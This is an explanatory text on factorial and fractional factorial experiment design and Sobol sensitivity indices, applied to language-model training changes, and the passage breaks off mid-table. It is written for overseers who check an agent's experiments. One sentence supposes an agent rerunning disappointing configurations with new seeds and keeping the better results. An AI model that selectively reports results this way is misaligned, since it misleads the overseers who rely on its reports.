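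The interaction coefficient in a regression also depends on how the analyst codes the factors. With −1 and +1, it is a quarter of the difference, or 0.015 in the worked example. With 0 and 1, it is the full 0.06, but A's own coefficient is then its effect when B is off, not its main effect. Gelman's readers discuss a hospital study in which a coefficient that applied only to small hospitals was misread as an average over all hospitals.

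Sengupta's figures give some idea of whether "half the main effect" suits language models. The Muon optimiser had a main effect of 0.051, and its largest interaction, written as a difference, was 0.024. Extra normalisation had a main effect of 0.019 and an interaction of 0.022 with expert layers, which send each token through a few small subnetworks. Half is about right for Muon and too low for normalisation, at least in this one study of models with about 50 million active parameters. Noise was also much lower than in the invented example: Sengupta estimates a standard deviation of 0.0036 between runs, which would reduce the 502 runs in the table to about 16.

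### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a training run takes 120 GPU-hours to reach a target loss. Change A alone brings this down to 60, change B alone to 40, and both together to 20. The changes interact on a scale of hours, because A saves 60 hours without B and 20 with it. They don't interact on a log scale, because A halves the time in both cases.

Neither scale is wrong. Yates wrote that the statistician imposes the additive law provisionally and that it is "not implicit in the data". An engineer who wants to predict the time for a larger job would do well to use logarithms, since "A halves it" held in both cases. An overseer deciding whether A is worth a code review pays for hours, so she needs the saving in hours, which is 20 once B is in place.

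The choice of scale hardly matters for small changes. Validation loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, another common measure of how well a model predicts text. If A and B lower the loss from 3.90 by 0.04 and 0.03 and don't interact on that scale, they lower perplexity by about 1.9 and 1.5, with an interaction of 0.06. The scale matters more when outcomes differ by multiples, as compute use often does, or when some runs fail badly.

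No change of scale removes an interaction that reverses a sign. In the worked example A lowers the loss without B and raises it with B. Any rescaling that keeps better outcomes better will preserve both directions, so A's effect will still differ between the two cases. (The argument applies to the average losses. If a few seeds give very bad results, averaging the logarithms can rank two configurations differently from averaging the raw numbers.)

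Sengupta's study may contain a reversal of this kind. One of the five changes adds a gate to the attention layers and narrows other layers to compensate. On average it raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the noise. Its interaction contrast with Muon was +0.0116, so the gate lowered the loss by about 0.010 without Muon and raised it by about 0.013 with Muon. This reading assumes that some higher-order effects are small, because Sengupta's selected runs can't separate them from the gate's average effect and its interaction with Muon. Sengupta does not say which of the other changes removes the gate's benefit.

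### Gains that do not multiply

People who track progress in AI often multiply efficiency gains together, which implicitly assumes that the gains don't interact on the log scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tests this assumption. It uses the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is 3 if the new recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the compute. Without an interaction on the log scale, changes with gains of 2 and 3 would together give a gain of 6.

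They started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a modern recipe, and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They tried several learning rates for each version and worked out how much compute it needed to reach a validation loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The older position encoding needed 1.44 times as much compute as the modern one, and normalising after each block needed 1.87 times as much as normalising before it. The compute needed differed by less than 5 per cent between learning-rate schedules.

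Then they trained a "Retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern recipe would be 3.55 times as efficient as this model, but the measured gain was 1.33. Against an LSTM, a recurrent network used in language modelling before transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

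The two shortfalls are largely the same. The step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer contributes about a factor of six to both totals (21.7 / 3.55 = 6.1 and 7.9 / 1.33 = 5.9), so almost all of the disagreement lies in the four later changes.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain, because the combined gains come from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas the separate gains come from one model size, trained on half as much data per parameter. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training curves would put the modern recipe 2.7 times ahead of the Retro transformer and 5.9 times ahead of the LSTM. By that measure, the four changes should have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave 2.7, a much smaller shortfall. The combined gain is below the product of the separate gains either way, but the contrast between 21.7 and 7.9 probably overstates the difference.

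Gundlach and colleagues call the combined gains "sub-multiplicative", but they measured each change by removing it from the full recipe, so the result suggests that the changes help each other rather than overlap. If an old recipe has efficiency 1, for example, two changes might each raise it to 2 alone and to 6 together. Removing either change from the full recipe cuts efficiency from 6 to 2, so each appears to multiply efficiency by 3, and the product, 9, is more than the true gain of 6. Adding each change to the old recipe instead multiplies efficiency by 2, and the product, 4, is less than 6. The same holds for four changes as long as they interact only in pairs.

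This fits the explanation Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They write that a Model T engine in a modern car might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. But they ran only the fully modern recipe, the fully reverted one and versions with one component replaced. A full factorial design over the four components would have taken 16 configurations and shown which pairs depend on each other. Its results would still have applied to only one scale of training, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute.

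### Which counterfactuals a contrast estimates

Textbooks usually define factorial effects as regression coefficients. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, object that this ties the effects to a statistical model, when the experimenter's question should determine them. They define the effects in terms of counterfactuals instead.

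They begin with a table that has a row for each experimental unit and a column for each combination of levels. The entry Yᵢ(z) is the outcome that unit i would have under combination z. On a farm the unit is a plot, and in training it can be a seed. With three factors each row has eight entries, the unit's *potential outcomes*. The effect of A on unit i is then

τᵢ = ¼ × (sum of the four Yᵢ(z) with A on − sum of the four with A off)

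The main effect is the average of τᵢ over all units. The formula for an interaction is the same, with the signs from that interaction's column.

The −0.02 in the worked example estimates how much the loss would change, on average over seeds, if someone switched A on while B and C were each as likely to be on as off. Hardly anyone is in that situation. An overseer whose configuration includes B faces the average over the two cases with B, which is +0.01. If she is unsure whether B will stay, she can weight the cases with and without B by her own probabilities instead of equally. A then raises the expected loss once she thinks B is more than five times as likely to stay as to go. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly note that, when summarizing effects across units, the median may suit some questions better than the mean.

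In a farm trial, we can observe only one entry in each row, because each plot gets one treatment. But Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if the experimenter assigns units to combinations completely at random, the contrasts are unbiased, meaning that their averages over all possible assignments equal the effects defined above. This holds even if the effects differ between units. In training, drawing a fresh seed for each run serves the same purpose as random assignment. An agent loses this guarantee if it reruns disappointing configurations with new seeds and keeps the better results.

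Unlike a plot on a farm, one training seed can go through all eight configurations, which fills in the whole row. Sengupta came close to this by giving every configuration with the same seed identical batches of text. Comparing full rows shows whether the effect of a change varies from seed to seed, which Dasgupta and colleagues note cannot be estimated when each unit gets one treatment. As with the slopes earlier, fixing the seed doesn't remove the effect of chance on any single row.

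The definitions also rest on the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. It requires that a unit's outcome depend only on its own combination, which fails if an agent reads the early results and adjusts the code for the later runs. It also requires that each level have no hidden versions. In Sengupta's study, "Muon on" meant a new optimiser together with a peak learning rate of 0.016, against 0.002 for the standard optimiser. An overseer who switched to Muon and left the learning rate at 0.002 would be training a configuration that was not in the design.

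## Fractional factorial designs and the effects they cannot separate

An overseer with ten on-off choices to check would need 1,024 runs for a full factorial design, even without repeats. Few of the 1,023 contrasts would interest her, since 968 of them measure interactions among three or more factors. The rest are ten main effects and 45 two-factor interactions. A *fractional factorial design* runs only a chosen part of the full set, such as a half or an eighth, so it cannot measure every effect separately. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, explain how to choose the part and what the experimenter loses.

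### Four of the eight runs

If there is only enough compute for four of the eight runs in the worked example with changes A, B and C, one good choice is the four with a plus in the ABC column.

| Changes in place | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | − | 3.86 |
| B | − | + | − | 3.87 |
| C | − | − | + | 3.84 |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | 3.81 |
| **Contrast** | −0.020 | −0.010 | −0.040 | |

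Each change is on in two runs and off in two, and every pair of changes appears in all four combinations. The contrasts for A and B are close to their values in the eight-run design, −0.020 and −0.005. But the contrast for C is −0.040, compared with a main effect of −0.070 in the eight-run design.

In these four rows, multiplying the signs under A and B gives the signs under C. Comparing runs with and without C is therefore the same as comparing runs where A and B have the same sign with runs where they have opposite signs. The contrast measures C's main effect plus the AB interaction, which is −0.070 + 0.030 = −0.040. Effects that a set of runs cannot separate are called *aliases*. More seeds would estimate the sum more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

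Box and Hunter write the rule for choosing these runs as I = ABC, where I is a column of plus signs. This *defining relation* gives all the aliases. Both sides can be multiplied by any letter, and letters that appear twice cancel because a column times itself is all pluses. Multiplying by C gives C = AB, and the other two letters give A = BC and B = AC.

The four omitted runs have the defining relation I = −ABC. In them, the contrast for C estimates C − AB and equals −0.100. An overseer would see an effect of −0.04 or −0.10 for the same change, depending on which half she received, and could not tell from her four losses that the average effect is −0.07.

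With four factors, I = ABCD is a better way to choose half the runs. Main effects are then aliased with three-factor interactions, such as A = BCD, and two-factor interactions with each other, such as AB = CD. Smaller fractions need several such relations, and the products of these relations also hold. A one-eighth fraction of eight factors takes 32 runs and three chosen relations, whose products give four more, so every effect has seven aliases.

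### Resolution III, IV and V

The *resolution* of a design is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, written in Roman numerals. I = ABC has resolution III, so main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, no main effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with another, and only interactions among three or more factors can distort them.

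Higher resolution takes more runs. These are the smallest designs of each kind in the handbook of statistical methods published by NIST, the standards institute of the United States government:

| Factors | Full factorial | Resolution V or higher | Resolution IV or higher | Resolution III or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 16 | 12 |
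| 11 | 2,048 | 128 | 32 | 12 |

Two designs with the same resolution and number of runs can differ in how many two-factor interactions they alias with one another. NIST compares two resolution IV designs for eight factors in 32 runs. In the first, 15 of the 28 two-factor interactions are aliased with other two-factor interactions, and in the second, 23 are. In the first design, none of the two-factor interactions involving factor 1 or factor 2 are aliased with each other or with any other two-factor interaction, so an experimenter who expects one change to interact with many others should assign it to factor 1 or factor 2.

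Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a resolution IV design to test four additions to an AI agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. The additions were semantic search over the documentation (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files (S), the same check as a tool the agent can call while working (X), and a short cheat sheet (M). One-at-a-time tests can't detect interactions, so the team ran eight of the 16 possible combinations. Search lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other addition changed it by more than about 0.011.

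S and X seem the most likely pair to interact, since both run the same check. But with I = RSXM, the SX interaction is aliased with RM, so the eight published averages give only the sum of the two. That sum is +0.002, which could mean that neither interaction exists or that they cancel. Ho and colleagues also ran S, X and M together, a combination outside their eight. The four main effects predict a score of 0.923 for it, and it scored 0.911. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.018 over three runs of that combination, so the result is consistent with the prediction, though the test could only have caught a large error.

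### Why the fractions often work

A fraction gives the right answers only if the effects it merges with the interesting ones are small. Experimenters rely on three beliefs about this:

- *Effect sparsity*: only a few of the possible effects are large.
- *Effect hierarchy*: main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones.
- *Effect heredity*: an interaction is unlikely to matter unless at least one of its factors has a sizeable main effect. A strict version requires this of all its factors.

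Sparsity can turn a fractional design into a full factorial in the factors that matter. A half-fraction of four two-level factors includes all eight combinations of any three of them, so if one factor turns out to have no effect, the experimenter has a full factorial in the other three. Box and Hunter note that 32 runs can include every combination of any three factors out of sixteen, where the full design would take 65,536 runs.

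Box and Hunter base hierarchy on smoothness. If the outcome varies smoothly with numerical factors, interactions among many of them are usually negligible over modest ranges. For categorical factors, they expect the same only where the versions behave somewhat alike, as two solvents might. A modest range of learning rates meets the smoothness condition unless it includes rates at which training diverges. The condition is much harder to justify for a factor that replaces attention layers with a different kind of layer. Box and Hunter treat these beliefs as provisional and recommend checking them as evidence comes in.

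In *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, a 2006 doctoral thesis supervised by Daniel Frey, Li measured how regular the effects were in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity all appeared as tendencies. Li also found that most active two-factor interactions raise the outcome when the main effects do, so they usually work against experimenters who use the main effects to lower it. One would expect this if effects multiply, as in the GPU-hours example, where each change saved less time once the other was in place. People who train models want to lower the loss, so by Li's pattern their gains should tend to overlap.

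The survey predates modern language models, and researchers who plan a factorial experiment may choose systems they expect to behave well. Heredity can also mislead in a particular case, as in the worked example, where B's main effect is only −0.005 but the AB interaction is +0.030. An analyst who trusted strict heredity would dismiss AB and attribute the −0.040 to C alone.

### Screening with very few runs

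When there are many factors and nobody knows which matter, experimenters often start with a *screening design*, using it to look only for large main effects. The extreme version is a family of designs that Robin Plackett and J.P. Burman published in 1946. A Plackett-Burman design with N runs, where N is a multiple of four, can test up to N − 1 factors, so 12 runs are enough for 11 factors.

The aliasing is more diffuse than in the designs above. In the 12-run design, each two-factor interaction adds or subtracts a third of its size in the contrast of every factor outside the pair. An interaction of 0.030 between two of eleven changes would shift the apparent effects of the other nine by 0.010 each. In total, 45 interactions can bias the estimate for any one factor. If they are small and have mixed signs they will partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed, and NIST recommends designs of this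 kind for finding large main effects when all interactions are negligible by comparison.

Suppose an agent reports that it screened eleven changes in 12 runs and dropped the eight with the smallest effects. The overseer can trust that a very large effect is probably real. She has less reason to believe that the eight dropped changes are useless, since an interaction that leaks into the estimated effects can make a useful change look useless as easily as the reverse.

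### Folding over

An experimenter who finds the results of one fraction ambiguous can run another. In the worked example, the first four runs gave C + AB = −0.040 and the other four gave C − AB = −0.100. The main effect C is half their sum, −0.070, and the interaction AB is half their difference, +0.030. *Folding over* means adding a second fraction of the same size with the signs reversed, as ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* explains.

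Adding a second set of runs with every sign reversed raises a resolution III design to resolution IV, according to *Improving Fractional Factorial Design Resolution*, part of the documentation for the software package pyDOE. Switching every factor to its other level flips the sign of each main effect but not of the two-factor interactions, because the product of two flipped signs is unchanged. An interaction that added to a main effect in the first set of runs therefore subtracts from it in the second. Seven factors need eight runs at resolution III, and eight mirrored runs separate all seven main effects from two-factor interactions. Reversing only one factor in the second set instead separates that factor's main effect and all its two-factor interactions from other main effects and two-factor interactions.

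Mirrored runs also help measure noise. The difference between a run and its mirror image contains no two-factor interactions, because they are the same in both. Eight such pairs give eight differences, and five factors have only five main effects to estimate. The variation in the differences that the main effects don't explain reflects noise, provided that three-factor interactions are negligible. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) shows that this noise estimate doesn't depend on which effects the analyst includes in the model.

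The second set of runs usually happens later than the first. If somebody updates the code or the data pipeline in between, the effect of the update is aliased with the interaction that defines the split (ABC in the example). An overseer who asks an agent to run the missing half should also ask it to use the same version of everything else.

### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta's study of language-model components, which the previous section used for its figures on interactions, is a fractional factorial design of resolution V. The baseline is a transformer with eight layers and 51.5 million parameters, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Sengupta tested five published changes:

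- **G** adds a gate to the output of each attention layer, and makes other layers narrower so that the parameter count stays about the same.
- **M** uses the Muon optimiser for the hidden weight matrices.
- **S** adds extra normalisation around each sub-layer.
- **E** replaces most of the feed-forward layers with small experts, 32 per layer, of which three process each token along with one that is always active.
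- **H** replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token.

A full factorial would have taken 32 configurations. Sengupta ran the 16 that satisfy I = GMSEH, those with an odd number of changes: five with one change, ten with three and one with all five. Each had two seeds, for 32 runs. The contrasts below are differences in validation loss, so a negative number under a single letter favours the change.

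| Contrast | Alias | Mean | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
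| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | +0.0027 | +0.0033 |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | +0.0042 | −0.0018 |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | +0.0014 | −0.0021 |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | +0.0012 | −0.0005 |

The estimates from the two seeds have a correlation of 0.996 across the 15 contrasts and 0.94 across the interactions alone. The configuration with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 at both seeds, 3.6792 and 3.6750. Experts (E) gave the largest gain, but that comparison is also the least even. The expert model has 161.3 million parameters, of which only 51.6 million are active for any one token, and the gain may come partly from the extra capacity.

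With one seed, the design has 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, so no results are left over to measure noise. Sengupta began with a method that the statistician Russell Lenth proposed in 1989 for this situation. It assumes that most true effects are zero, so the spread of their estimates reflects the noise. Sengupta took the absolute values of the 15 seed-0 contrasts and multiplied their median, 0.0094, by 1.5 to get 0.0141. Discarding contrasts larger than 2.5 times that value removed E, M and H. Multiplying the median of the remaining twelve by 1.5 gave 0.0102 as the estimated standard deviation of a contrast. A contrast from 16 runs has half the standard deviation of a single run, so this implies run noise of about 0.020.

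The repeated runs gave 0.0036, less than a fifth as much. That estimate pools five runs of the configuration with H alone and the seed-to-seed differences in the other fifteen. Under Lenth's estimate, only E, M and H stood out from noise. Using the measured noise, Sengupta puts the margin for a two-seed mean at ±0.0043 after adjusting for 15 comparisons, and ten of the 15 contrasts exceed it. Lenth's method overestimated the noise because effect sparsity did not hold here. Sparsity may fail often in studies like this one, since all five changes had already been published as improvements.

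Heredity doesn't help much with the aliases in the table either. The suggestion that the gate helps without Muon and hurts with it is based on the GM contrast, +0.0116, which is aliased with SEH. Under the hierarchy principle, we would read this contrast as GM because that is a two-factor interaction. But G has almost no main effect, while S, E and H all have clear ones, so strict heredity favors SEH. The two principles conflict in the same way for the other three contrasts that pair the gate with another change.

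Sengupta also cautions that the study covers one model size, one source of text and one training length, and doesn't equalise training time or energy. Preliminary sweeps set the learning rate for each optimiser but not for each architecture, and they used the same validation text as the final comparison. Two seeds give little evidence about whether every configuration is equally noisy, and runs with the same seed share their data, so their errors may be correlated.

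Sengupta also found and repaired two numerical faults during development. One let a position in the text use information from the next token, which produced very low, invalid losses. It occurred only at a particular network width, and tests on narrower networks had missed it. In a factorial table, a bug like this would make whichever combination triggered it look excellent.

### Checking the map against the baseline

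In any half-fraction of this kind, no two runs differ by exactly one change. Switching one factor flips the sign of the product in the defining relation, so the new configuration falls in the half that nobody ran. Removing the gate from Sengupta's best configuration leaves M, S, E and H, which is outside the design, as are the results of the other four single removals. Sengupta points out that the gate's near-zero average doesn't show that removing it would help. An overseer can still use the contrasts to predict what a removal would do, but the prediction depends on the assumption that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

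The all-off baseline is also outside the design, and Sengupta did run it at seed 0. Adding the gate alone to it lowered the loss by 0.019. The paper doesn't set this result against what the contrasts predict, but the published numbers are enough to do so. The effect of G when every other change is off is its average contrast minus its four interactions:

G − GM − GS − GE − GH
= 0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042)
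= 0.0021 − 0.0014
= +0.0007

The map predicts a rise of about 0.001, but the measured value fell by 0.019. The gap of about 0.020 is as large as the main effect of extra normalisation.

Seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the baseline's predicted and observed loss. The prediction is a weighted sum of 16 runs, and with these weights it has the same standard deviation as one run, 0.0036. The baseline run is also noisy, so the difference should have a standard deviation of about 0.005. The gap is nearly four times that. This assumes that the baseline is no noisier than the other configurations. Running the baseline with a second seed would be a simple check.

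The design includes the configuration with the gate alone, and 16 coefficients fitted to 16 losses reproduce each loss exactly, so the whole error is in the baseline. Working back from the all-five loss of 3.6792, the map gives a baseline of 3.878, while the measured difference gives 3.898.

The algebra of the aliases shows what has to be missing. Apart from noise, the gap equals

(sum of the ten three-factor interactions) − (sum of the five four-factor interactions) + (the five-factor interaction) ≈ −0.020

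One comparison isn't enough to identify which of these 16 effects are responsible. If only three-factor interactions matter, they could average −0.002 each, half the margin Sengupta uses for noise. Each high-order interaction could therefore be nearly negligible and the prediction still be wrong by 0.020, because all ten three-factor interactions enter with the same sign at this corner. At other corners their signs differ, so the error could be smaller or go the other way. In particular, the gap doesn't determine the effect of removing the gate from the best configuration.

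It does affect what the study shows about adding changes to a plain model. The design includes all five single-change configurations, so their losses are known relative to one another, and the measured baseline determines how far each loss is from the plain model's.

| Change to the baseline, seed 0 | Gain predicted by the contrasts | Gain from the measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| E alone | 0.069 | 0.088 |
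| M alone | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| H alone | 0.056 | 0.075 |
| S alone | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| G alone | −0.001 | 0.019 |
| Sum of the five | 0.190 | 0.288 |
| All five together | 0.199 | 0.219 |

Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, and the contrasts support this, since the predicted gain from all five changes is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Against the measured baseline, however, the gain is about a quarter smaller than that sum. Li's survey would lead one to expect this overlap when people push an outcome down. The shortfall also affects how to read the two-factor interactions. The ten measured contrasts total −0.0045, but each includes a three-factor effect. If those effects total −0.020, the two-factor interactions total about +0.015, so on balance the changes reduce each other's gains.

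Separating these effects requires the missing half of the design, which includes the baseline and all five configurations with one change removed. Reversing every sign in the 16 configurations gives that half. Sengupta mentions a complementary selection as a way to resolve the ambiguity. It would have taken 16 more runs, the same number used for second seeds. If the noise is the same, running all 32 configurations with one seed each estimates the main effects as precisely as running 16 with two seeds each.

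A few repeats of a single configuration would have given Sengupta a rough estimate of the noise before the second seeds measured it directly. Until then, Lenth's figure of 0.020 made repetition look more urgent than it was. Sengupta had five runs of the H-only model, and four extra runs like those would have been enough to show that the noise was far below 0.020 and that the compute was better used on the other 16 configurations.

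## Variance decomposition and Sobol indices

The losses of Sengupta's 16 configurations, averaged over the two seeds, have a standard deviation of about 0.060. An overseer who wants to know which of the five changes mattered most would rather have one number for each change than 15 contrasts. The usual way to get these numbers is to divide the variance of the outcome among the factors. The resulting shares are called *Sobol indices*, after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol.

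Sobol indices rest on a theorem about splitting a function into parts. Wassily Hoeffding published a version of the split in 1948, according to *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020). Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the theorem in the form used here and showed how to estimate a function's sensitivity to any group of its inputs.

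### Splitting an outcome into parts

Suppose that, in the first example, one coin flip decides whether change A is on and another decides whether change B is on. The average loss is then 3.8775, and each of the four losses is that average plus a part for A, a part for B and a part for the pair.

| Changes in place | Mean | A | B | AB | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.8775 | +0.0075 | +0.0025 | +0.0125 | 3.90 |
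| A | 3.8775 | −0.0075 | +0.0025 | −0.0125 | 3.86 |
| B | 3.8775 | +0.0075 | −0.0025 | −0.0125 | 3.87 |
| A, B | 3.8775 | −0.0075 | −0.0025 | +0.0125 | 3.88 |

For n factors X₁ to Xₙ, with any number of levels or a continuous range, the general form is

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ)

with one constant, n single-factor terms, a term for every pair, and so on up to a term that involves all n factors. That makes 2ⁿ terms in total.

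Without a further rule, many splits would work. Someone could add 0.01 to the mean and take 0.01 off every entry in the A column, and the rows would still add up. The rule that removes this freedom is that each term must average to zero over each of its own factors, whatever the levels of the others. In the table, the AB entries with B off are +0.0125 and −0.0125, which average to zero, and so do the two with B on. Prieur (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives the theorem: if the factors are independent and the outcome has a finite variance, exactly one split obeys the rule. Its terms are

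f₀ = E[Y]
fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀
fᵢⱼ = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

and so on. Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome when Xᵢ has a given value and the other factors vary.

The variance of Y is the average of (Y − f₀)². Squaring the sum of the other terms gives the square of each term plus the products of different terms. For any two different terms, some factor appears in one and not in the other. Averaging their product over that factor first gives zero, because one term averages to zero and the other doesn't change. All the products therefore drop out, leaving

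Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₙ

where each V is the variance of one term. In the example these are 0.0075², 0.0025² and 0.0125², which add up to 0.00021875, the variance of the four losses. A accounts for 26 per cent of it, B for 3 per cent and their interaction for 71 per cent.

The argument requires *independent* factors, meaning that the level of one gives no information about the levels of the others. Otherwise the averages would use different probabilities in different places and the products would not vanish. Factors in logged runs are usually not independent, but an experimenter who sets the levels can make them so. E[Y | Xᵢ] is then also the average outcome from *setting* Xᵢ, which is the quantity the overseer needs.

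*Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives an extreme case in which one online video is an unauthorised copy of another. The two always match, so an analyst cannot tell from data on their content which one explains an outcome, and can credit the original only by knowing which video was copied. A similar problem would arise in Sengupta's study if an analyst treated the optimiser and the learning rate as separate factors, since the two always changed together. Gao and Zhao extend the indices to dependent factors, but the analyst has to supply a diagram of which factors cause which.

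### First-order and total indices

The *first-order index* of a factor is the share of the variance that comes from its single-factor term:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

For any factor, Var(Y) is the sum of Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) and E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)], the average variance that remains once Xᵢ is fixed. The first-order index is therefore the expected share of the variance removed by fixing the factor. In the example, the losses with A off are 3.90 and 3.87, with a variance of 0.000225, and those with A on have a variance of 0.0001. The average, 0.0001625, is 26 per cent below the original variance. This reduction is an average over the two levels, and fixing A at "off" would raise the variance slightly, from 0.000219 to 0.000225.

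The *total index*, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced in 1996, adds up every share that involves the factor, alone or in an interaction:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

A factor's total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed all the other factors and varied only this one. For A it is 26 + 71 = 97 per cent, and for B it is 3 + 71 = 74 per cent. These add up to 171 per cent because the interaction counts towards both. The sum of the total indices is the function's *mean dimension*, the average number of factors that each share of the variance involves, weighted by the size of the share. It is 1 if no factors interact and 1.71 here.

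The *Shapley value*, from game theory, provides shares that include the interactions and still add up to 100 per cent. It divides each interaction equally among the factors involved, which gives A 61 per cent and B 39 per cent. But the equal division is a convention, and neither percentage is the share of the variance that would disappear or remain if either factor were fixed.

There is another way to write the total index that brings it closer to the overseer's question. Draw a configuration at random and record its outcome Y. Then draw a new value for Xᵢ alone, leave everything else as it was, and record the new outcome Y′. The total index is

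Tᵢ = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

because two independent draws from a distribution with variance v differ by 2v in mean square. Gao and Zhao compare this to studies of non-identical twins, in which a second person grows up in the same environment with different genes.

For an on-off factor with even odds, both indices depend on the effect of switching it on in each background. For A, this effect is −0.04 without B and +0.01 with it. The first-order index is the square of the average effect (−0.015 for A), divided by four times the variance of Y. The total index is the average of the squared effects, divided by the same quantity. So effects in opposite directions can cancel in the first-order index, while the total index is zero only if switching the factor makes no difference in any background.

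### A product of two factors

Let Y = X₁X₂, with X₁ and X₂ drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. X₂ averages zero whatever the value of X₁, so E[Y | X₁] = X₁ × E[X₂] = 0. This average is constant, so its variance and the first-order index of X₁ are both zero. The first-order index of X₂ is zero for the same reason.

The variance of Y is E[X₁²] × E[X₂²] = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Fixing X₂ leaves a variance of X₂²/3, which also averages 1/9, so the total index of each factor is 1. Fixing one factor removes none of the variance on average, although fixing both removes all of it.

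Gao and Zhao use a version in which each factor is either −1 or 1. Someone who recorded only X₁ and Y would find them statistically independent and probably conclude that X₁ was irrelevant, although switching X₁ always reverses the sign of Y. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, mentions a chemical example in which the amounts of two elements may have little effect separately, while compounds containing both have a large effect.

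The zeros also depend on the input ranges. If X₂ runs from 0 to 2 instead, its average is 1, so raising X₁ raises Y on average. With the same formula for Y, the first-order index of X₁ becomes 75 per cent and the interaction accounts for the other 25 per cent.

### The Ishigami function

People who write sensitivity-analysis software often test it on a function that Tsutomu Ishigami and Homma published in 1990:

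Y = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁

Each factor is uniformly distributed between −π and π. *The Ishigami function*, a page in the documentation of the uncertainty-analysis library OpenTURNS, lists the exact variances, which are easy to derive.

Fixing X₁ and averaging over the others gives 3.5 + (1 + 0.1 × π⁴/5) sin X₁, because X₃⁴ averages π⁴/5. The bracket is about 2.948 and sin X₁ has a variance of ½, so V₁ = 2.948² / 2 = 4.346. X₂ appears only in its own term, and sin² X₂ has a variance of 1/8, so V₂ = 49/8 = 6.125. Fixing X₃ and averaging over the others gives 3.5 whatever the value of X₃, since sin X₁ averages zero, so V₃ = 0. The remaining variance comes from X₁ and X₃ together:

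V₁₃ = 0.1² × Var(X₃⁴) × ½ = 0.01 × (16π⁸/225) × ½ = 3.374

The total variance is 13.845.

| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| X₂ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.24 |

X₃ multiplies sin X₁ by a factor between 1 and 10.7. A larger factor raises Y when sin X₁ is positive and lowers it when sin X₁ is negative. These effects cancel on average, so the first-order index of X₃ is zero. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would drop X₃ from the study and miss about a quarter of the variance, which comes from its interaction with X₁.

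The most important factor also depends on the index used, since X₂ has the largest first-order index and X₁ the largest total index. If the analyst can fix only one factor, X₂ is the better choice, because fixing it removes 44 per cent of the variance on average. X₁ has the larger effect when its interaction with X₃ is included.

### Five changes to a language model as shares of variance

The same calculation works on the contrasts from Sengupta's half-fraction of 32 configurations. A contrast c between two equally weighted groups contributes c²/4 to the variance. The factor of 1/4 is common to every term, so each contrast's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of all 15 squared contrasts. That sum is 0.01451, using the means over the two seeds.

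| Change | Contrast | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, experts | −0.0983 | 66.6% | 68.3% |
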